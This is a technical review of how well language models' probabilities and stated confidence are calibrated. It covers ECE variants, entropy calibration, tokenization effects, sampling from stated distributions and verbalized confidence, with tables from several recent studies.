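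Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9, the next token 0.09, and all the remaining tokens 0.01 in total. If the true figures are 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08, the model underestimates the total probability of the remaining tokens by a factor of eight. But the predicted and true probabilities in the lowest bin both add up to 0.1, so the Full-ECE is again zero. Bins with boundaries at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on would separate the second token from the remaining tokens and expose the error.

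The class-wise ECE has a different problem, which is that its maximum shrinks as the vocabulary grows. It averages the error over all tokens in the vocabulary, and the errors for one prediction add up to at most 2. With 50,000 tokens, the result cannot exceed 0.00004, even for a model that is always certain and always wrong.

Liu and colleagues recommend Full-ECE partly because it is stable. When they varied the number of bins from 5 to 500, its standard deviation was about 8% of its mean, compared with 41–45% for the class-wise version. It also fell steadily during the training of the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2 model. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a measure detects the errors that matter. In the example with "the" and "a", Full-ECE is zero with any number of bins.

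### How well calibrated next-token probabilities are

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides the most extensive recent evidence. It tests 45 public models from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families, with 7 million to 73 billion parameters. It uses 96 web texts from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them, which gives about 90,000 predictions per model.

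They fit a correction that receives only the model's probabilities, not the text, and measure how much it improves the average log score on other texts. This avoids grouping forecasts. If the model is auto-calibrated, no such correction can help on average. An improvement is therefore evidence of miscalibration, and its size is a lower bound on the total error.

The first correction adjusts the probability $p$ of the top token to

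$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-a\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}-b\bigr)}$$

and scales the other probabilities up or down to match. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues choose $a$ and $b$ to fit half of the texts and measure the result on the other half. The largest improvement for any model was 0.044% of its log score. But they point out that this correction leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged, so it cannot detect errors in them.

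They therefore also tried corrections to the whole distribution. One was temperature scaling, one adjusted each token separately, and one was a small neural network. All the improvements were below 0.34%. These are the results for some of the models, as a share of the original log score:

| Model | Top-token correction | Best whole-distribution correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.010% | 0.33% |
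| Pythia-12B | 0.044% | 0.11% |
| Delphi-447M | 0.014% | 0.31% |
| Delphi-9.7B | −0.003% | 0.13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.001% | 0.02% |

For most of these models, the top-token correction could remove almost none of the detectable error. Within each family, whole-distribution corrections improved the larger models less than the smaller ones.

Such small percentages make the calibration look better than it is, because small errors in probability barely change the log score. If the top token has a probability of 0.50 when it should have 0.52, correcting it improves the log score by only 0.0008, about 0.035% of Pythia-12B's average score per token. An improvement of 0.044% is therefore compatible with typical errors of about two percentage points.

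The top-token ECE results are similar. ECE was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for the Pythia models and between 0.6 and 1.3 for the Qwen models. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it was 0.8 points lower for the largest model than for the smallest.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a small improvement does not prove that little error remains. The correction may be too simple, or there may be too little data to fit it. In an earlier version of the test, a larger neural network made Pythia-70M's log score more than 20% worse. The network had learned patterns that did not carry over to new texts, so its failure did not show that Pythia-70M was calibrated.

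The test is more convincing for small models that predict one byte at a time, because each prediction has only 256 possible outcomes and the researchers had over two million bytes of test data. A neural-network correction improved the smallest of these models by 7 to 9 thousandths of a bit per byte, and the largest by less than 0.4 thousandths. Each improvement was less than 1% of the gap between the model's predictions and the best possible ones.

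Together, the results suggest that base models are close to calibrated on ordinary web text, at least for their top token. The findings do not apply to post-trained models, which are often overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) also reports this overconfidence.

### Entropy calibration

In these tests, the model predicts each token of a text that a person wrote. When it generates its own text, each prediction depends on the tokens it has already chosen, and small errors can build up.

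Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied this with a condition that Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2020. A model is *entropy calibrated* if its average log score on its own text equals its average log score on human text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y\sim p}\bigl[-\ln p(\hat Y)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim \text{human}}\bigl[-\ln p(Y)\bigr].$$

The left side is the model's entropy, or how uncertain it is while writing. Text tends to become incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

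Cao and colleagues tested base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, each from a prompt that included the first 128 tokens of the human version. The average log score per token stayed roughly constant or fell slightly as the human continuations went on, but the entropy per token kept rising over the models' own continuations.

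Larger models were not much better at avoiding this on ordinary text. The error was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.05 for articles and stories and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have an error about 11% smaller on text and 50% smaller on code. The newer families did somewhat better on text, with a power of about −0.13, or a 26% smaller error for the same increase in size.

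Rare tokens offer a possible explanation. If a model happens to write a token that it saw only once in training, it may not know how to continue, and its next choices become more erratic. In human text, a token's frequency falls roughly in proportion to $1/r^{\alpha}$, where $r$ is its rank from most to least common. In a simplified version of the problem with $m$ training tokens, the chance of writing such a rare token is proportional to

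$$m^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

For the stories, $\alpha$ was 1.11, so a thousand times as much training data would only halve the chance. For code, $\alpha$ was 1.5, so the same increase would cut the chance to a tenth. This fits the slower improvement on text, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

Developers can lower the entropy by reducing the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. This makes the text more coherent but worsens the log score on human text, because it gives too little probability to unusual continuations that people do write. Instruction tuning had a similar effect in these experiments and left the largest models with too little entropy.

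Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about the rest of the text after choosing that token. But the procedure requires a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step, so nobody could use it in practice.

Entropy calibration compares only two averages, so it is a weak condition by itself. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would satisfy it perfectly, because its log score would be $\ln 50{,}000$ per token on any text, including its own. The condition is more useful for detecting when a good next-token predictor starts to go wrong than for judging whether its probabilities are right.

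### One text, many token sequences

Language models assign probabilities to sequences of tokens, and the same text can correspond to many sequences. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". With this vocabulary, "cab" can be a single token, "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three separate letters. Its true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all four sequences.

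Most evaluations use only the standard token sequence that the model's tokenizer produces. If the model gives some probability to a different token sequence for the same text, a next-token check counts this as an error, even though a reader would see no difference.

Longer texts have too many possible token sequences for anyone to add up all their probabilities. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates that its own abstract can be split into tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary in more than $10^{267}$ ways. It also proves that computing the exact probability of a text is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, which no known method does efficiently.

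Researchers can still estimate the total by sampling alternative sequences. Chirkova and colleagues did this for GPT-2 and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, using 30 sampled sequences for each text. The difference in log score between the standard sequence and the estimated total was usually below 0.5%. It was larger for text with many long or unusual words:

| Text | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
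| News | GPT-2 | 0.3% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.5% |
| Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.6% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 2.0% |
| French | BLOOM | 0.1% |
| Urdu | BLOOM | 1.0% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.3% |

These differences are small, but the improvements that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues got by correcting miscalibration were also small, all below 0.34%. The models and texts were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, a tester who finds a very small calibration error at the token level should consider whether alternative spellings could explain it.

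The effect on the probability of a whole text grows with the text's length. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the difference was 0.005 bits per character. At that rate, the true probability would be about 7% higher than the usual figure over 20 characters, and 32 times as high over 1,000 characters.

Geh and colleagues found that the standard sequence usually has nearly all of the probability, but individual words can also be exceptions. For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", the standard sequence had only 0.04% of the total, while a slightly different split had 99.5%.

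Converting token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte would avoid some of these problems. It would also make models with different vocabularies easier to compare and reduce the number of outcomes to 256. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes an efficient way to do this, but the method works only if the token sequences that can occur meet a certain condition.

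### What to compare the probabilities with

Apart from special cases, such as prompts that state a probability, nobody knows the true distribution of the next word. Most long contexts appear only once in a collection of text, followed by a single word. Testers can check whether a model's 30% predictions come true 30% of the time across many contexts, but not whether 30% was right in any one of them.

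One alternative is to ask many people to continue the same text. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used the Provo Corpus, a collection of 55 short English passages. For each of 2,687 points in these passages, about 40 people had read the text so far and guessed the next word. Ilia and Aziz sampled whole words from several models and compared their frequencies with the human ones. They measured the distance as

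$$\frac12\sum_w |p(w)-q(w)|,$$

which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no words in common. As a baseline, they also split the human answers into two groups and compared these with each other.

| Forecaster | Distance from human answers | Top-word ECE against the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.42 | 0.11–0.14 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM (176 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 0.07 |
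| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Even the distance between two groups of people is large, mostly because the groups are small. If 20 words were equally likely, two groups of 20 people would have an average distance of 0.51 by chance alone. But all the models were further from the human answers than other people were. GPT-2 did worst where the text left many continuations open. Ilia and Aziz estimate that GPT-2 would match the human baseline only if about 60% of its distributions were replaced with human ones.

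By ECE, GPT-2 looks better calibrated than people. Ilia and Aziz conclude that ECE is unreliable for language models and advise against using it. However, ECE and the distance measure different things. A model's top word can be right as often as its confidence implies while the rest of its probability is spread over words that few people would choose. ECE is therefore still relevant to someone who only needs to know how often the top word will be right, while the distance matters if the text should be as varied as human writing.

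The human answers are also an imperfect reference. People guessing the next word may favour predictable words, while the passage's author may have chosen a less obvious one. A base model learns to predict what authors write, so even a perfect model's predictions could differ from people's guesses.

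## Whether token probabilities match a distribution that is known

Some prompts determine the correct distribution. If a prompt describes a blind draw from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the probability of red is 99/197. A tester can then compare the model's full predicted distribution with the correct one, without collecting outcomes or grouping similar forecasts.

### Marbles in a bag

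In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) built about 200,000 prompts of this kind from templates. In most, someone draws a marble from a bag containing marbles of two colours. Others ask which species of tree was struck by lightning, or ask for a whole number picked uniformly from a range. For each valid answer, the researchers added up the probabilities of its common spellings, such as "red" and "Red", with and without a space in front.

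With the 98 blue and 99 red marbles, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, but the correct probability was just over 50.2%. Some models' answers depended more on the order in which the colours were mentioned than on the number of marbles. GPT-4o-mini often chose the colour mentioned first, and Llama 3.1 8B often chose the colour mentioned second.

Base models were harder to judge. On the marble prompts, they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, since a sentence can continue in many other ways. Instruction-tuned models usually put much more probability on the valid answers, but concentrated it too heavily on one of them.

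### Total variation distance

Later studies often measure the error with *total variation distance*, which Ilia and Aziz used to compare models' word choices with people's. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome under the two distributions. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. With two outcomes, it is the difference in the probability of either one, so GPT-4o's distance in the marble example is 0.49.

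Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give a more extreme example. They told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, that a coin had a 0.005 chance of landing heads, and asked for one toss. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678, a total variation distance of 0.67 from the stated distribution. After they trained it to sample better, the probability fell to 0.041 and the distance to 0.04. Heads was still about eight times as likely as it should have been, but total variation distance barely reflects this error because the outcome is rare.

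Often a tester can't read the probabilities directly and has to sample replies and count them. Even a perfect sampler then has a positive distance, because a limited number of draws never reproduces the target exactly. On average, a perfect sampler gets:

| Target | 10 draws | 500 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Uniform over ten digits | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Uniform over 1 to 100 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

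Arabi and colleagues therefore subtract the perfect sampler's average distance from the measured distance. The difference, called the *excess*, averages zero for a perfect sampler, however many draws or outcomes there are, which makes different targets easier to compare.

The subtraction can understate large errors, though. If a model always answers 42 when asked for a uniform number from 1 to 100, its true distance is 0.99, but its excess after 500 draws is only 0.82. Using the model's exact probabilities avoids this problem because there is no sampling noise to subtract. Arabi and colleagues calculated them for 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes each and found a median distance of 0.37, so the error was present before any token was drawn.

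### Training a model to sample

A higher temperature cannot correct the probabilities for the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, because it never changes which outcome is assigned the higher probability. Across 100 targets from distribution families not covered in training, choosing the best temperature for each target with knowledge of the answer removed only 19% of the excess distance.

Arabi and colleagues' training method has the model answer the same prompt 64 times. A reply with outcome $x$ gets the reward

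$$2\,\bigl(q(x)-\hat p(x)\bigr),$$

where $q(x)$ is the target probability and $\hat p(x)$ is the share of the other 63 replies with the same outcome. If 44 replies say heads, each of them gets $2(0.005-43/63)=-1.36$, and each reply of tails gets $+1.39$. Training therefore makes heads less likely until its frequency is close to the target.

The reward method reduced the median excess on the unfamiliar families from 0.59 to 0.38 and hardly changed the model's MMLU score. Supervised training on the target probabilities reduced the excess to 0.41, but the MMLU score fell by ten percentage points.

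### Named distributions

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard distributions such as the Poisson and the binomial. They asked each model for a single value in 1,000 separate requests per distribution. Ten of the models failed a statistical test at the 1% level on every distribution, and the eleventh passed on only one.

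With 1,000 draws, a model can fail the test when an event that should happen 70% of the time happens 74% of the time, so a failure need not mean a large error. But many of the errors were large. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 70% chance, seven models were off by about 0.3, roughly the error a model would make by giving the likelier answer every time.

Small samples can hide such failures. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, gave models 448 problems with known distributions, including named distributions, short programs and descriptions of random processes. They counted a problem as passed if a test did not find the model's draws clearly inconsistent with the target:

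| Model | Passed with 10 draws | Passed with 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super (the best model) | 89% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 5% |

Letting models reason first helped little. Among the four models that Abaskohi and colleagues tested this way, the largest gain with 100 draws was 3.5 percentage points. Stronger models released since then may do better.

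### Right on average, wrong at each step

Models do somewhat better when they write many values in one reply. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the median model passed on one of the 15 distributions this way, and the best passed on six. The values already written are part of the model's input, so later values can compensate for any that are missing.

But a good list does not require good probabilities. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) separates the distribution that the task asks for, the token probabilities at each step and the frequencies in the finished list. In one task, eight models wrote long lists of digits from 1 to 9, in which 4 should make up 20% of the list and every other digit 10%. Converted to total variation distance, the errors for three of the models were:

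| Model | Token probabilities, each step | Token probabilities, averaged over the list | Finished list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Small | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

DeepSeek-V3 put nearly all its probability on one digit at each step, but varied the digit enough that the frequencies in the list were almost right. The digits were therefore not independent draws. DeepSeek-V3 behaved like the marginally calibrated forecaster described earlier, who announces a single value with certainty each time.

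Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that a model may choose a value while it reasons, before it starts its answer. The answer token could then have a probability near 1 even if the model had chosen the value at the right odds. To judge such a model fairly, a tester has to sample whole replies.

### Numbers written digit by digit

Many models write a number as several tokens, so no single token carries the probability of a count. Suppose a model writes one digit per token, followed by a token that ends the number. Its forecast for the number of visitors to a shop might be:

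| Count | First digit | Second digit | Third digit | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 0.6 | – | 1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The counts 99 and 100 are adjacent but start with different digits, while 100 starts with the same digit as 1 and 1,999. The size of an error in a token's probability is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error in the count. If the model gave "9" a first-digit probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the total variation distance would be 0.4, but the expected count would fall only from 99.5 to 98.8. If it instead gave a probability of 0.1 to ending the number after "10", the distance would be only 0.05, but the expected count would fall to 95.0.

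For counts, a measure that takes the order of the values into account is therefore more informative. One is the *Wasserstein distance*, $\sum_k |F(k)-G(k)|$, where $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distribution functions of the forecast and the target. It is 0.7 for the error in the first digit and 4.5 for the error in where the number ends. The PIT checks for counts also apply once an analyst has multiplied the digit probabilities to get the probability of each count.

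The calculation also works in reverse. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, start from a target distribution and work out the right probability for each next token:

$$\frac{\text{total probability of numbers that start with the digits so far and this token}}{\text{total probability of numbers that start with the digits so far}}.$$

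They used these values to train 12 models on 24 families of distributions. On 12 other families, the Wasserstein distance, scaled by the width of the target, typically fell by a factor of two to four. The training made some models worse at arithmetic.

Sampling enough numbers to estimate a distribution is slow. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to avoid the sampling by reading the distribution from the model's internal state before it writes any digits. They gave Llama 2 7B series of numbers to continue, sampled 100 continuations of each, and trained small networks on these samples to predict the quantiles of the next number the model would write.

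Piskorz and colleagues describe the resulting intervals as well calibrated, but this refers to the model's own samples. A 95% interval should contain 95% of the numbers the model would generate, but it may not contain 95% of the actual values. For example, if the model would almost always predict sales of 40 to 50 units, that interval may describe its predictions perfectly but be useless to a shop that sells 70.

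### Whether a model ought to follow the stated odds

A language model's token probabilities arguably need not match the odds stated in the text it continues. A base model learns to predict what people write, and a novelist who mentions 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones can have the character draw whichever colour suits the plot. If writers choose red 80% of the time in such passages, the calibrated next-token probability of red is 80%. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their standard, which requires the probabilities to match the stated odds, is a normative assumption.

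Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that next-token probabilities can also mislead testers about what information a model has used from its prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 8B information about a coin, either as a record of 64 tosses or as a probability reported by a source. When the share of heads in the record rose by ten percentage points, the model's probability of heads on the next toss rose by 7.4 points. When the reported probability rose by ten points, the model's probability rose by only 0.1 points. But when they asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, the model's estimate followed the reported probability. A tester who looked only at the next-token probability would have concluded that the model had ignored the report.

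The objection is much weaker when the prompt asks for a random draw with stated probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested GPT-4o this way in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When asked to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the model answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. The model therefore used the probabilities, but only to pick the more likely answer.

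That might be a sensible response to a request for a best guess. But the small Qwen model favoured heads for a coin that almost never lands heads, which is wrong even as a best guess.

A neural network's output can be random even though the network itself is deterministic. As Jang and colleagues point out, the model only has to provide the right probabilities, because the software that picks each token supplies the randomness.

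### Failing to sample and failing to know

A model might give poor samples because it has not learned the distribution, or because it has learned it but cannot sample from it accurately. Jang and colleagues tried to tell these apart by asking GPT-4o either to sample from a distribution or to write out the distribution's probabilities. Across five target distributions, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for the samples and 0.03 for the written probabilities.

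However, the prompts stated the targets, so an accurate description may be little more than copying. Naming a distribution is also easier than working out its probabilities. The small Qwen model identified the distribution's type and parameters at least 90% of the time for five of six families. But when Arabi and colleagues had it write out probabilities for unfamiliar families, the probabilities were about as inaccurate as its draws.

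Opinion surveys are a better test because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, and separately asked it to estimate the distribution of answers. The simulated answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones, compared with 0.22 for the direct estimates, so GPT-4o had information about public opinion that its simulated answers didn't reflect. The direct estimates were closer even on the 25 questions where they were worst (0.34 against 0.49).

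Post-training seems to widen this gap. Jang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo 2 through its training, and its average distance from stated targets rose at every stage:

| Stage | Distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| After preference training | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.44 |

Gu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they asked models for a digit drawn uniformly from 0 to 9. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the post-trained version gave one digit 66%. Base models are better samplers but still unreliable. Each of the three base models that Jang and colleagues compared with its post-trained version was far off on two of five targets.

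The gap matters when a system has to be unpredictable. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to choose which of four servers to inspect, picking each equally often so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who always targets the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time against a uniform choice, but 97% to nearly 100% of the time against the models.

It also matters to anyone who uses repeated samples to measure uncertainty. If a model represents the odds as 70 to 30 but gives the likelier answer every time, a method such as semantic sampling, which uses the share of matching replies as the confidence, will give 100% however many samples are taken. Asking the model for the probabilities directly may work better. A developer who needs real draws can put a random number in the prompt, and Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn that number into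 a draw from a simple distribution.

If the model has not learned the distribution, neither remedy is enough. Its description may be as wrong as its samples, and training it to sample from that description would reproduce the error. The tester needs real outcomes to check whether the description is right.

A coin test measures whether a model can imitate chance. A model that fails it may still vary its answers to factual questions more when it is likely to be wrong, in which case agreement between repeated samples would still help show whether an answer is right. A tester can check whether its answers vary this way only on questions with known answers.

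## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

Users cannot see the token probabilities of many commercial models, and drawing dozens of samples for every question takes a lot of compute. The alternative that takes the least compute is to ask the model how sure it is. The percentage it writes in reply is its *stated confidence*.

### Three different numbers

A written "90%" is itself a string of tokens, which the model picks from its next-token probabilities like any other text. Suppose a model names Paris as a capital and then writes a confidence:

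| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Total probability of all replies that give Paris | 0.75 |
| Confidence the model writes | 90% |
| Probability of writing "90" at that point, instead of "80" or "95" | 0.60 |

Nothing in how a language model works forces these numbers to agree. The 0.60 is only the chance that the model would write 90 again if it repeated that step.

An analyst can check a model's stated confidence in the same way as a rain forecast, because both predict a yes-or-no event, in this case whether the answer is right.

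### Clustering on round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, the later version of *Rescaling confidence*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions. The questions came from MMLU, the school maths set GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three favourite values made up 78% to 92% of its replies:

| Model | Most common value | Share of replies | Accuracy at that value | Distinct values |
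|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 15 |

The exact figures may not be reliable. For all six models, the gap between the favourite value and its accuracy grows by exactly four percentage points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by another four from GSM8K to TruthfulQA. Real measurements are rarely so regular. But other researchers have found the same clustering in other models, so the general pattern is probably correct.

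Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because those numbers are common in their training text. When two open models were about to write their confidence, multiples of five accounted for over 90% of the combined probability of the five most likely tokens. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a model that usually writes round numbers must give them high probabilities whatever the reason.

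The scale on which a model states its confidence also matters. All six models had a lower ECE on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100 (for example, GPT-5.2 had 0.05 instead of 0.08). Unusual scales worked badly. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, a reply of 90 should have meant 75%, but the models kept writing numbers near the top of the scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell clearly outside the range.

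### What clustering does to calibration checks

Clustering lets the analyst check common confidence values without choosing any bins. If a model writes "95" for 400 of 1,000 answers, the analyst can count how many of those 400 are right. Rare values are still a problem, because two answers with a confidence of 87 are too few to estimate reliably how often such answers are right.

Binning can distort ECE more than usual when most stated confidences fall on bin edges. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for 50 answers, of which 47 are right, and 100% for another 50, of which 48 are right. Its accuracy is 94% for the first group and 96% for the second, so grouping by exact value gives an ECE of 0.04. With ten equal bins, the result depends on where answers at exactly 90% are placed. If they go in the 80–90% bin, the ECE is still 0.04. If they go in the 90–100% bin, all 100 answers share a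 bin in which average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero.

Dai and Wang found a similar effect. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins that held equal numbers of answers. On the 0 to 20 scale, the two values differed by only 0.006.

Clustering also leaves few places to set a threshold. Suppose a company wants a person to check the less certain half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. It can send the 32% of answers with a confidence below 100, or it can send all of them. To send half, it would have to add answers chosen at random from those marked 100.

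Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, measure this loss with the number of *effective levels*,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_v p_v^2},$$

where $p_v$ is the share of replies with the value $v$. A model that used ten values equally often would have ten effective levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 17 values in Dai and Wang's experiment, but because 68% of its replies were 100, it had at most about two. In Fan and colleagues' own tests on maths and code, models that wrote their confidence as text had fewer than ten effective levels, even after training that rewarded calibrated reports.

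### How well calibrated recent models are

Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted depends on the model and the task. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions in July 2026. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, a quarter required precise calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

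They scored the stated confidence by its squared distance from 1 if the answer was right and from 0 if it was wrong. This is half the two-class Brier score. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% averages 0.1875:

| Forecaster | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
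| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| Guessing with 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. A model would score 0.367 if it was always certain and was wrong 37% of the time.

These scores measure how well a model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, as well as its calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been calibrated and scored 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 was better, which shows that it could also tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. The comparison also depends on how refusals were scored. Several OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declined to quote from copyrighted books, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

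Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, measured calibration more directly. In September 2026, they asked 19 language models to label texts for features such as humour, persuasion and political ideology, and to state a confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated the ECE separately for each of 15 tasks. The table gives the median across tasks:

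| Model | ECE | Labels with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

The better-calibrated models reported high confidence much less often. Some of the other results are harder to interpret because DeepSeek V3.2 gave no usable confidence for 55% of items, and the ECE excludes those items.

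Many of these labels are matters of judgement, which helps explain the high errors. The answer key has one label per text, but trained annotators often disagree. If only 70% of experts would choose the most popular label for a text, a model that picks that label with 95% confidence is overconfident, even though it has found the best answer.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, provides a comparison of the same models on different tasks, also from September 2026. The models read values from charts and answered 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents, three times each. For the documents, they had either only the relevant files or the whole collection. These are the average stated confidence and the accuracy:

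| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Claude Fable 5: stated | Claude Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Documents, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Documents, whole collection | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

(The last row for Fable 5 covers the 118 answers that came with a number.)

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence stayed at about 98% on every task, so a test on charts alone would make it look almost perfectly calibrated, even though it was badly overconfident on documents. Fable 5's average confidence also changed little with the difficulty of the task, so it was underconfident on charts and overconfident on the whole collection. Its confidence was more useful within a task. On the whole collection, it was right on one of the six answers to which it gave less than 60% confidence, and on 89% of those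 to which it gave 90% or more.

Some of the measured overconfidence on documents comes from grading errors. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Across six models, 72% of the answers graded wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%. After a provisional regrading, this fell to about 50%. With only 41 questions, small differences between models mean little.

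The kind of question may also explain why models did comparatively well on the July benchmark. In a question about the colour of a kiosk, the wording alone shows that any answer is a guess, and a model can use that to state 25%. The wording of a request to label a text or find a figure in a document doesn't show that the answer might be wrong.

Calibration can vary greatly between tasks, even for a model built to return probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that chooses from a list of labels and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. Its ECE was 0.063 for recognising features of Indian English and 0.538 for rating empathy in peer-support conversations. On the empathy task, it gave its chosen label a probability of at least 90% for 78% of the items, but only 38% of those labels were right. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking the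 model's confidence on a small labelled sample for each new task before relying on it.

### How the result depends on the procedure

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or token probability is better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result can depend on which prompt is used when calculating the token probability. They tested all 20 combinations of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. In each, they kept the model's answers and stated confidences fixed and calculated the token probability of those answers after different prompts, averaging over the tokens so that longer answers were not penalised.

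| Measure, averaged over 20 combinations | Stated confidence | Token probability after the bare question | Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

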